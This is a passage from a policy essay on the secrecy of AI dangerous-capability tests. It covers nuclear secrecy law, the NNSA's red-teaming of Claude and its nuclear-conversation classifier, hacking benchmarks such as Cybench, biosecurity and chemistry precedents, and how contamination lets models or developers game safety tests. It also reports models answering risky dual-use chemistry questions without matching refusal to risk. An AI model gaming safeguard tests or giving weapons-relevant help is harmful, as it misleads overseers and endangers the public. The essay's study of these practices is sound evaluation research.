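The argument goes further for models with openly published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer of a closed model can filter its outputs, so perhaps only a particular output would be secret, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filters. If users can retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, then the weights, or the part that holds the secrets, might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. Nobody could recall such a model after its release.

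The criminal provisions apply only to people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. A developer could argue that it doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't know in advance what a model will write. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed the magazine met the standard once the government had shown that the article could do harm. AI companies would be in a worse position because they have publicly warned that their models may soon pose nuclear risks. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic wrote that frontier models were substantially closer to posing real risks in cyber and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

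Zhang and Henderson's view that there is a high chance of liability seems too confident, because the theory rests largely on one preliminary injunction against a magazine that knew exactly what it was about to print. But a company's lawyers may advise silence even if they don't expect to lose in court. A developer that published a high score on a nuclear weapons test would create evidence that it had reason to believe its model was dangerous. The Act could therefore discourage companies from publishing results that are not themselves secret.

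Zhang and Henderson think the Act could also override state laws on nuclear information, including parts of bills such as California's SB 1047. The legislature passed that bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

### Radiological information

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The usual example is a dirty bomb, which combines conventional explosives with radioactive material. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources that contain no plutonium or enriched uranium, so most information about them is not Restricted Data.

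Weaker rules protect some information about nuclear and radioactive materials. Under the ordinary classification system, officials can classify government information about weapons of mass destruction or about programs for safeguarding nuclear materials. The Atomic Energy Act also lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear sites, restrict unclassified information about such things as guard forces, alarms and transport routes, known as Safeguards Information. The commission's security regulations also require companies and hospitals that hold large radioactive sources to limit access to their security plans.

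These rules mainly protect government knowledge and the security arrangements at particular sites. None of them makes a privately written question about dirty bombs classified from the moment it is written. If the law alone decided what testers disclose, radiological tests could be about as open as chemical ones.

### Who tests for which risk

In October 2024, the US government divided the testing of AI models among its agencies. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25, gave the Department of Commerce the lead on voluntary, unclassified tests before a model's release. Commerce was to work through the AI Safety Institute, a testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI by October 2026. The center's remit included cyber,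 biological and chemical risks but explicitly excluded nuclear risk, which the memorandum assigned to the Department of Energy (full text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024).

Within the Department of Energy, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) leads the government's safety testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The nuclear weapons agency is therefore also responsible for testing radiological risk, even though most radiological information has a different legal status from nuclear weapons information.

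The memorandum also contains the fullest public description of how the nuclear tests were supposed to work. The department was to set up facilities for classified and unclassified tests, and testers could use Restricted Data and classified information about threats. Staff would regularly update a set of automated tests, and experts could question a model directly through an interface. Lawyers and engineers would work out how to move companies' models, open-weight models and the government's own models into these facilities quickly and securely.

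Once the NNSA had a model at the right level of classification, it would have 30 days to complete a first evaluation. Testers would try the model without significant changes and, where appropriate, after extra training or other modifications that might improve its performance.

The results would go to the president in a yearly report. According to the law firm Covington's summary of the memorandum, the report would include the findings, recommendations for corrective action, and an assessment of whether the testing tools were adequate. One purpose of the corrective action was to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The drafters didn't ask for a public version of the report.

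Biden ordered classified cyber tests from the National Security Agency as well as classified nuclear tests, and he asked several agencies to plan classified chemical and biological ones. But Commerce led the unclassified cyber, chemical and biological tests, while the Department of Energy was responsible for both classified and unclassified nuclear tests. Biden's instructions therefore allowed some nuclear testing to be unclassified.

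NSM-25 no longer provides a public legal basis for this division. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum is mostly about speeding up the adoption of AI in military and intelligence work. It encourages joint red-teaming with companies to help secure their AI technology and calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security. It does not assign nuclear or radiological testing to any agency or mention Commerce's testing center.

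Even so, the arrangement may still be in place. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which might contain new assignments. His memorandum leaves agencies' statutory powers intact, and no presidential memorandum can override the Atomic Energy Act. The Commerce center did not need Biden's memorandum to begin work, since it had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI two months earlier, in August 2024.

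### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

The best-documented nuclear tests of an AI model also predate the 2024 memorandum. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the first report on the project. Anthropic put the model in a Top Secret computing environment through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, and believed it was the first frontier model to be placed in one. This let the NNSA's experts ask questions based on what they knew without revealing their secrets to Anthropic's staff. The agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

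Anthropic did not disclose what the experts found, citing the sensitivity of the work. It told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA started building a safeguard. According to Anthropic, the NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency deliberately wrote it at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

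Checking the classifier was harder, because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. They used synthetic prompts instead. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic improved the classifier based on the agency's feedback, and they repeated the process. A company spokesperson said there were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

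The public knows less about the radiological side. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), a trade publication, links the classifier to preventing dirty bombs, but Anthropic's description mentions only nuclear weapons.

The partnership's future has been uncertain since February 2026, when O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that the administration had told all US agencies to stop using the company's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson quoted in Salem (2026), *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses of the company's technology, but did not say what would happen to the safety tests. The order, as reported, did not distinguish between testing a model for danger and relying on it for government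 work.

### What the published figures reveal

Anthropic reported that in the synthetic test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures measure a safeguard rather than Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons, for which neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published a score.

The figures do reveal something that Anthropic didn't state, which is the mix of prompts. Let p be the share of prompts that were harmful. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the overall error rate is the miss rate multiplied by p:

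0.038 = 0.052 × p

This gives p ≈ 0.73, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the share was between about 71% and 75%.

If there were about 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones. A classifier can wrongly flag none of 80 benign prompts and still have a false positive rate above zero. If its true rate is f, the chance of no false positives in 80 independent prompts is (1 − f)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 3.7%. The test is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

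Even a small false positive rate matters, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. At a false positive rate of 3.7%, it would also flag about 3,700 harmless conversations, so only one flag in 40 would be correct. At 0.1%, it would flag about 100 harmless conversations, and roughly half of the flags would be correct. A test with 80 benign prompts is too small to distinguish these two rates.

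The overall accuracy of 96.2% is the least useful of the three figures because it depends so much on the mix of items that should and shouldn't be flagged. A useless classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73% on this test, and an equally useless one that flagged nothing would score 99.9% in the illustration above.

Anthropic concluded from the synthetic test that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. When the company tried it on real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognized these as discussions of the news. Anthropic reported the mistakes and said that real conversations were more complex than its test prompts, but it didn't publish a false positive rate for real traffic. That rate would be more informative than anything in the synthetic test.

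There are two other reasons for doubt. Anthropic refined the classifier using the test results and then retested it, but doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts. If they don't, they probably make the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught some of the company's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but they were using deliberately concerning prompts, and someone trying to avoid detection would write less obvious ones.

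The red-teaming is even harder to assess, because the public doesn't know whether the NNSA's experts got anything dangerous out of Claude. If they didn't, the model may have been safe, it may have had little nuclear knowledge, or the experts may not have pushed it hard enough. An outsider would need at least the method and an overall result to distinguish between these possibilities.

### How much the law explains

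The nuclear case suggests that the hazard alone does not decide what testers disclose. The basic design knowledge is about 80 years old, two young physicists reproduced much of it from public sources in the 1960s, and the Frontier Model Forum's workshops concluded that terrorists mainly lack fissile material. Yet AI tests for nuclear risks are the most secretive of the four. The Atomic Energy Act explains this secrecy, because it makes no exception for information that has become less useful to attackers. Such information stays secret until an official releases it.

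Defenders of nuclear secrecy can reply that the main concern is states, not terrorists. A state may already have fissile material, or a way to make it, and could use design details to save time, get more weapons from the same material, or avoid a test explosion that would alert other countries. The Nth Country Experiment doesn't refute this. Its participants produced one design on paper, and experts with better computer codes disagreed with their calculations, which suggests that the laboratory still had knowledge that was not in the open literature. Morland's article was about the hydrogen bomb, which is harder to design than the weapon the Livermore physicists worked on.

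Defenders of secrecy can also point to the definition of Restricted Data, which covers the production of plutonium and enriched uranium as well as weapon design. Producing these materials is the step that stops most attackers, so a model that could help a state do it would be dangerous even if every bomb design were public. These arguments justify secrecy for advanced design and production, but they are much less convincing for the elementary information that physicists have worked out repeatedly since the 1960s.

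Zhang and Henderson doubt that controlling information is the right approach. Morland and John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976, both faced legal trouble after combining public information. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people get AI models that can do the same, governments might do better to focus on later steps toward a weapon. Controlling fissile material is the obvious option.

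Secrecy law doesn't fully explain why results go unpublished. The NNSA wrote risk indicators that it could share with a private company, so officials can separate useful information from secrets when they want to. They could probably also publish an overall verdict on a model, such as whether it gave more help than a textbook would, without releasing any test items. The Act doesn't obviously forbid this, and the government can declassify whatever the Act does cover. When no such verdict is published, the likelier reasons are official caution and the absence of any duty to publish.

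Radiological tests support the same conclusion. A dirty bomb would normally do far less harm than a nuclear weapon, and most information about one isn't automatically classified from the moment it's created. If testers followed either the severity of the hazard or the letter of the law, they would disclose more about radiological tests than about nuclear ones. But the government gave both to the same agency, and the public has seen no results from either. The radiological tests seem to have inherited the nuclear weapons agency's secrecy, even though the statute that first required it doesn't generally apply to them.

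## The case from history: computer security, biology and chemistry

No law makes information about hacking, biology or chemistry secret from the moment someone writes it down, so testers in these fields inherited mostly customs rather than laws. By the time AI researchers needed tests, hackers had been publishing their puzzles for years, a small group of biologists had learned to worry about publication, and chemists had few customs about handling information.

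### Hacking competitions and their public tasks

Capture-the-flag competitions are much older than today's language models. The contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, was the subject of an academic paper by 2003. Universities, companies, government bodies and player clubs now hold new competitions every year, and the teams that solve the most challenges win prizes.

A challenge probably loses most of its value to the organizers after the contest, because the teams have already seen it. It is still good practice for beginners, and many organizers put their old challenges online, often with a writeup that explains the solution step by step.

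The habit fits the wider culture of computer security. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, describes some of its customs in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023). Security researchers who find a flaw give the maker perhaps 90 days to fix it, then publish a detailed post on how they found it so that others can learn to find similar ones. They also try to break into any new system they encounter. Kaufman thinks these habits are good in computer security but would be bad in biosecurity. He had only about a year's experience in biosecurity and had learned computer security on the job, so his comparison is an informed impression.

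AI researchers therefore had a free supply of tasks with known answers. *InterCode* (2023) introduced a system for testing how well language models write code when they can run it, see the result and try again. Most of its experiments involved ordinary work such as database queries. To show what else the system could do, the paper also used tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high school students. Each task consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. The model works inside a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, because its commands could damage a real one.

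Collecting the tasks was slow, even though there was a public supply. One part of the *InterCode* paper describes a set of 100, but the limitations section lists only four and attributes this to the work of curating them by hand. *Language Agents as Hackers*, which presents the benchmark as InterCode-CTF, reports that the team had collected and checked all 100. The models of the time had rudimentary knowledge of security but could not carry out tasks with several steps.

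All of InterCode-CTF is public, including the answers. Each task includes a file with both the description and the correct flag, as *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) explains.

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) later used the benchmark partly because it was prominent in earlier research, even though some tasks had to be left out because nobody could solve them. In September 2026, *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* used it again to test small models that run on local machines. This is good evidence that openness was inherited. Researchers kept using public tasks because earlier researchers had used them, and they didn't have to decide again whether the tasks should be public.

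### Cybench's reasons for publishing everything

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) wanted tasks harder than high school puzzles, so they built *Cybench* from 40 challenges used in four professional-level competitions between 2022 and 2024. Hack The Box, a company, supplied 17 of them. SekaiCTF and Glacier, which clubs of players organize, supplied 12 and 9, and HKCert, a Hong Kong government contest, supplied 2. When they announced the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues thanked all four organizers for publishing the challenges with detailed writeups.

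The competitions also provided a measure of difficulty, the time the fastest human team needed, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

Cybench split tasks into subtasks so that a model could earn partial credit. In one task, a website asks for a login and a one-time password. The player has to notice that the supplied files contain the login details and that a programming error makes it possible to skip the one-time password. The paper prints the answers to the task's five subtasks, including the flag. Every task also comes with a script that solves it, which the team uses to check that the task still works. Cybench published its method, tasks, answer key, transcripts and scores.

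In the main comparison, eight models had one attempt at each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 of the 40 tasks without being given the subtasks as hints. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

The Cybench team explains on its website that it released its code and the details of its runs because its testing "did not reveal significant risks" and it expected the release to do more good than harm. The team argues the case more fully in its paper. It was also releasing an agent, the software that lets a model issue commands and see the results, but the weakness of the models limited what an attacker could do with it. Security professionals already rely on open-source attack tools such as Metasploit, which criminals can use too. Other researchers had published similar agents and benchmarks, so one more would add little risk.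 Governments needed evidence to regulate AI sensibly, and other scientists needed the code to reproduce the results.

Most of these arguments weigh harm against benefit, so the Cybench team was not simply following custom. But the comparison with Metasploit and the point about earlier releases both depend on what the field had already published. The point about earlier releases is reasonable, because only the risk added by a new release counts. It also means that each release makes the next one easier to justify, so the custom of publishing can continue after people have stopped examining it.

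The reason given on the website depends on what models could do in 2024. Zhang and colleagues warned that AI agents might soon be far better than older hacking tools and that releasing their own work could hasten this. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber, and nobody could say that testing it revealed no significant risks.

Cybench's tasks are still fairly safe to publish because their solutions only give access to practice machines, however capable the model that finds them. The weakness of the models was really an argument for releasing the agent, whose risk depends on the model it uses. Someone could later connect the agent to a stronger model and point it at a real system. A model's low score on a test is very weak evidence that the questions are safe to publish.

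### The H5N1 dispute

Biologists also publish by default, because open publication lets other scientists see the methods and repeat the experiment. In 2011, few journals had prepared for exceptions. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a survey of 400 life-science journals about dual-use papers, which report research that people could use for good or harm. Of the 155 journals that replied, only 7.7%, or about 12, had a written policy. One editor seemed to think that a dual-use policy involved two methods of peer review.

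That year, Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted another to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. Both teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a model for flu in humans.

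The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel it had set up after the anthrax attacks of 2001, to review the papers. In December 2011, all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key details and share them only with researchers who needed to know them. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board mainly thought that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. The board had no legal power to enforce its recommendation, but the journals agreed to it, although *Science* wanted a written plan from the government for sharing the details with responsible scientists who asked for them.

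*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the board's request unprecedented, which is a little too strong. In 2005, the Department of Health and Human Services asked another journal not to publish a paper on how terrorists might poison the US milk supply. The journal published it and argued in an editorial that open inquiry makes the public safer.

The agreement on H5N1 lasted about three months. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. After reviewing revised versions of the papers, the board reversed itself in March, voting unanimously to support publishing one and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). *Nature* published its paper in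 May, and *Science* later published the other.

The board's consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical explanation. There was no good international system for passing the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to create one. On this account, the board found that it could not keep the details from people who might misuse them without also keeping them from people who needed them, but it never concluded that they were safe for everyone to read.

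Biology's most famous argument over secrecy therefore ended in full publication. US policy then focused on catching dangerous work at the proposal stage, because it is almost impossible to control where a paper goes once it has been written. Under a March 2012 policy, agencies reviewed federally funded research on any of 15 named pathogens and toxins if it might have one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. Under a 2013 framework, H5N1 research could receive funding only if the scientists expected to share the results broadly.

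### From influenza to AI tests

The dispute affected specialists in biological threats more than biology as a whole, and AI companies went to those specialists for tests. Gryphon Scientific, which built the 60-question set with OpenAI, had earlier worked on the aftermath of the H5N1 papers. In 2014, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make certain viruses more harmful or contagious. Gryphon carried out the official study of the risks and benefits of such research and delivered it in April 2016.

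Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and one of SecureBio's founders, contributed to these debates with *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018). The paper discusses a laboratory's assembly of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The scientists published their methods and journalists then spelled out the implications, which together spread the hazardous information efficiently. Esvelt was not sure that the benefits justified the risks. SecureBio later wrote the virology questions that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and kept them private.

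The vocabulary also carried over from biology to AI. The US government calls the experiments it reviews "dual-use research of concern", and Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) titled their paper *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. Several of them work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

These specialists inherited something like a habit of asking, before each publication, whether it should be an exception to openness, rather than a general preference for secrecy. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), for example, proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and keeping data open in almost every other domain.

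FutureHouse published ProtocolQA questions, while SecureBio kept its virology questions private, although both sets deal with problems in laboratory work. The testers may have followed the customs of their own professional community, or they may have judged how dangerous the subject was, since troubleshooting work on viruses is more hazardous than fixing mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols. These two cases can't show which explanation is right.

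### Chemistry's controls on substances

Chemists had fewer disclosure practices to pass on, because their main controls apply to substances and factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It publicly lists dangerous chemicals and the ingredients used to make them, and requires member countries to declare certain sites that handle them and admit inspectors. The treaty forbids helping anyone make a chemical weapon, but it does not make chemical knowledge secret, which would be hard because the same knowledge is useful for medicines and pesticides.

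Export controls come closer to regulating information. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues review how people in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology share sensitive findings. They explain that export controls often cover technical data, diagrams and instruction as well as equipment, but generally exempt basic scientific research and anything in the public domain. A company can therefore escape the controls by publishing. For example, a chemist might need a license to email a sensitive test question to a colleague abroad, but not to post it online. The public-domain exemption therefore gives test writers no legal reason to keep their questions private.

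Wasil and colleagues have no section on chemistry, perhaps because chemists have few customs for handling information that a review could cover. The best-known case of AI and chemical weapons supports this explanation, because the people involved had to decide for themselves what to publish.

In 2020, a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina drug company, to speak about how AI might be misused. The company's software normally looks for promising drugs and avoids toxic ones. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had it look for toxic molecules similar to the nerve agent VX instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, including VX and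 other known chemical weapons.

Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They reported the outcome, the time it took and the general approach, but let only the journal's reviewers see the specifics of the method. They did not make or test any of the molecules. They also briefed the White House's science office and suggested that developers of such software screen users through wait lists or provide access only through a controlled interface.

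This division is close to the one OpenAI now uses for biology. Urbina and Ekins deliberately accepted an attention hazard because people can't act on a warning they haven't heard.

The caution seems to have come from arms control rather than from chemistry. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an article about the conference, notes that speakers often feel the invitation encourages them to think about how others could misuse their work. Without that invitation, the company might never have run the search, and chemists would not have had it as a precedent.

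Experts disagree about how dangerous the withheld material is. The result showed that someone could easily redirect drug-discovery software toward toxic molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the result did not show that the new molecules were toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory did not work in practice. If she is right, the full list of 40,000 candidates would save an attacker less work than people might expect from its length.

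Later research raises doubt about whether withholding information works. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, left sensitive chemicals out of the training data for models that predict chemical properties. The models could still extrapolate to those chemicals. Adding noise to the sensitive data, which made predictions about those chemicals less accurate, worked better than omitting it. The experiment studied machine learning models, not human readers of a test, but a skilled chemist may also be able to infer withheld information from what is published.

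### Whether the old reasons still apply

An inherited custom can still be right. The people who started it may have had a good reason based on the hazard itself, and that reason may also apply to AI tests.

The reason for openness applies to competition puzzles, which are as harmless when an AI model solves them as when a student does, but not to attacks on real, unpatched software. Anyone who followed the habit of openness without considering the reason for it would have released those attacks too.

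Computer security also has restrictive customs. Emergency response teams, which help organizations deal with attacks, often label information with one of four colors. According to Wasil and colleagues, recipients may share information labeled white with anyone but may not share information labeled red at all. Hong Kong's emergency response team runs HKCert and publishes its puzzles with their solutions. If the team handles live threats as such teams usually do, the same organization is open about puzzles and guarded about real attacks. That difference seems to reflect the hazard, which weakens the idea that testers from computer security publish simply because their field is open.

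The biological custom is harder to judge. In 2011, the board was worried about new results that would have told readers how to do something hardly anyone knew how to do. A test question is different, because an expert has to know the answer before anyone can grade it. The board's reason therefore doesn't apply to questions that a good textbook would answer.

But another possible reason for secrecy is that an answer key would put some practical laboratory knowledge in writing for people who have never worked in a laboratory. SecureBio's virology questions and the Gryphon set both test this kind of knowledge, which people mostly gain through laboratory work. This is a good reason to keep the key private, but a weaker reason to hide the method or the scores.

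The practical objection that defeated redaction in 2012, that the board had no way to get the details to the right people, is also somewhat weaker now. The owner of an AI test can often run it on the developer's model and report the score without revealing the questions, as SecureBio did with a pre-release version of Astra. For material that must be shared, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access, and the Frontier Model Forum's second tier serves a similar purpose for test details.

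Biosecurity specialists disagree about the lessons of their field's history. Wasil and colleagues cite the withholding of the botulinum toxin sequence as responsible conduct, because the discoverers still shared it with colleagues who could work on an antitoxin. Lewis and colleagues leaned toward more disclosure in the same case. Test writers who borrow from this field have to choose between these lessons, and their choice probably depends partly on the hazard they are testing for.

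In chemistry, the old controls offer almost no guidance, because they were meant to stop people from making and stockpiling weapons. Urbina and Ekins' reason for withholding is more useful. It applies to lists of dangerous molecules that a model has produced, and so to some transcripts and answer keys, but not to scores, which may be why they published theirs.

Cases where people carry a custom into another field are a better test of inheritance. In *The Paraphrase Project*, researchers at Microsoft and several partners treated a biological weakness much as security researchers treat a software flaw. They found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software that screens DNA orders no longer reliably recognized them. They worked with four DNA companies to develop and deploy patches. The full paper appeared in *Science* in 2025, two years after Microsoft's first technical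 report.

Patching before publishing is a custom from computer security, and it suited this case because the companies could update their software. The researchers adapted it to the biological danger. According to National Academies proceedings, a report on the pilot project came out only after extensive review of the risks of releasing it, and the reviewers' opinions varied widely.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues noticed a split within computer security. OpenAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested models with hacking-competition tasks but had not released the tests for others to run, while university researchers published InterCode-CTF and Cybench in full. Neither the danger of the material nor the field's habits easily explains the difference, since a puzzle on a practice machine is no more dangerous when a company owns it, and all of these groups drew on the same tradition.

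## The case that withholding protects the test and its owner

The third explanation is that owners keep tests private for reasons that have little to do with weapons. They fear contamination, they can sell a private test, and a regulator or opposing lawyer can quote any results they publish.

If this explanation is right, we would expect owners to keep harmless tests private too, and some do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website from a company that tests AI models, lists results from 17 benchmarks. Two of them measure how well a model's safeguards hold up when someone seeks help with chemical or biological weapons. Another measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and publishing it would not help anyone build a weapon. The company withholds the items of all its benchmarks solely to keep them out of training data. It publishes each model's scores by name.

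### DualChem

The clearest recent case is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI announced on October 28, 2026. Scale builds tests and training data for AI developers and governments. DualChem is the first product of a research agreement that Scale signed in February 2025 with the US government's AI testing center, now called CAISSI. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

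DualChem has 600 questions on laboratory chemistry, including molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemistry experts wrote them so that the same request could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning harm (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Earlier safety benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognize.

Scale ran more than 30 models on the questions, and they averaged about 50% accuracy, with the best reaching about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. If they answered a similar mix of questions, people with a model did no better than the average model alone. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain. Because the participants had chemistry degrees, the 16-point gain may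 not apply to a novice who has never studied chemistry.

The models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. That is not always a mistake, because every question also has a legitimate use and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, which Sehwag had expected them to do. The models' severity ratings also matched the experts' only weakly.

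Scale says it withholds the data to keep the test valid. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test instead of the skill. He said the key was to use something models had never seen, so that the government could trust the results. Sehwag's announcement describes the questions but doesn't say whether any are public or why Scale withholds the rest.

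Scale could also have cited the hazard. Sehwag warns in the announcement that guidance that helps a graduate student fix an experiment could also make misuse easier, and an answer key to 600 such questions would contain a lot of that guidance.

WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the WMDP benchmark, is a public alternative to DualChem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses a fixed version of the WMDP-Chem questions and their published answer key, so anyone can repeat the test on another model. The Beam team acknowledges that multiple-choice questions about chemistry don't show whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation. DualChem comes closer to measuring that, but outsiders can't repeat it without Scale's cooperation.

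### How contamination distorts a score

A test can become contaminated even if no developer cheats. Developers train models on huge collections of internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and blog posts that discuss the answers. Some test writers add a "canary" to their files, a unique string of characters that developers can search for to remove those files from the training data. This works only if developers search for the string and everyone who copies a question also copies the string.

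Simple arithmetic shows how much damage a leak can do. If a model has memorized a share m of the answers and gets a share a of the other questions right, its score is:

score = m + (1 − m) × a

If an average model, with a true accuracy of 50% on DualChem, had memorized 34% of the answers (204 of the 600), it would score 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.67. This is the same as the best model, so nobody could tell the two apart from their scores.

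How much contamination matters for safety depends on what the test measures. In a test of dangerous knowledge, memorized answers push the score up, so contamination mostly causes false alarms. A low score is still informative, because the model failed even though it might have seen the answers. Contamination is more dangerous in a test of safeguards. If a developer trains a model to refuse the exact requests in a public test, the model will look safe on that test but may still answer the same requests in different words. Gray Swan's two weapons benchmarks test safeguards, and DualChem partly does, because it measures refusals as well as accuracy.

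A public test of knowledge can also produce a score that is too low. Researchers designed WMDP partly to test "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a trained model. A developer who used the public questions to check its progress might remove just enough knowledge for the model to fail the test and leave related knowledge in place. The low score would then overstate the model's safety, which would benefit a company that wants to show its model is safe.

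The need for fresh questions, rather than hazard, may also explain part of the difference in disclosure between cyber and biology tests. AI researchers can replace a contaminated hacking task with a free one from a recent competition. Biologists have no similar supply, because each good question takes hours of an expert's time, and some of OpenAI's biology tests depend on unpublished experimental data that only a laboratory could replace. An owner who can't easily replace a test has more reason to protect it, even if the questions are harmless.

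### NIST's platform for private data

The US government is building a general system for this kind of testing. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). A division other than CAISI runs it. Anyone who accepts the rules can apply to submit a model or a dataset with a task. NIST runs the models on the data in a sealed-off environment, so the people who build the models never see the questions.

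According to the road map from NIST (2026), keeping data unreleased removes the risk of contamination and allows the use of data "where public distribution is undesired". The second reason could cover hazards, trade secrets or patients' privacy. NIST eventually wants to handle controlled unclassified information, the government's label for material that is sensitive but not secret.

The first three tasks deal with quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics data and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. NIST is therefore using the same arrangement for ordinary science that SecureBio and Scale use for dangerous subjects. This supports the view that private test data is becoming normal practice in AI testing generally.

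AITE's design also gives data providers a reason to withhold their datasets. A provider has to bring an original dataset that others can't access, and in return learns how leading models perform on it. A published dataset would no longer qualify. NIST does plan to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, task, score and margin of uncertainty, because publishing scores doesn't contaminate the dataset.

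AITE is still very small. It launched with three tests and results from one model. NIST warns that performance on AITE's tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

### Cybench reaches its ceiling

Cybench shows what can happen to an open test. In 2024, the best model solved only 7 of its 40 challenges without hints. Anthropic issued a system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and *Section 3*, a set of notes on its cyber chapter, gives these success rates on the 35 challenges that the company's systems could run:

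| Model | Cybench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% |

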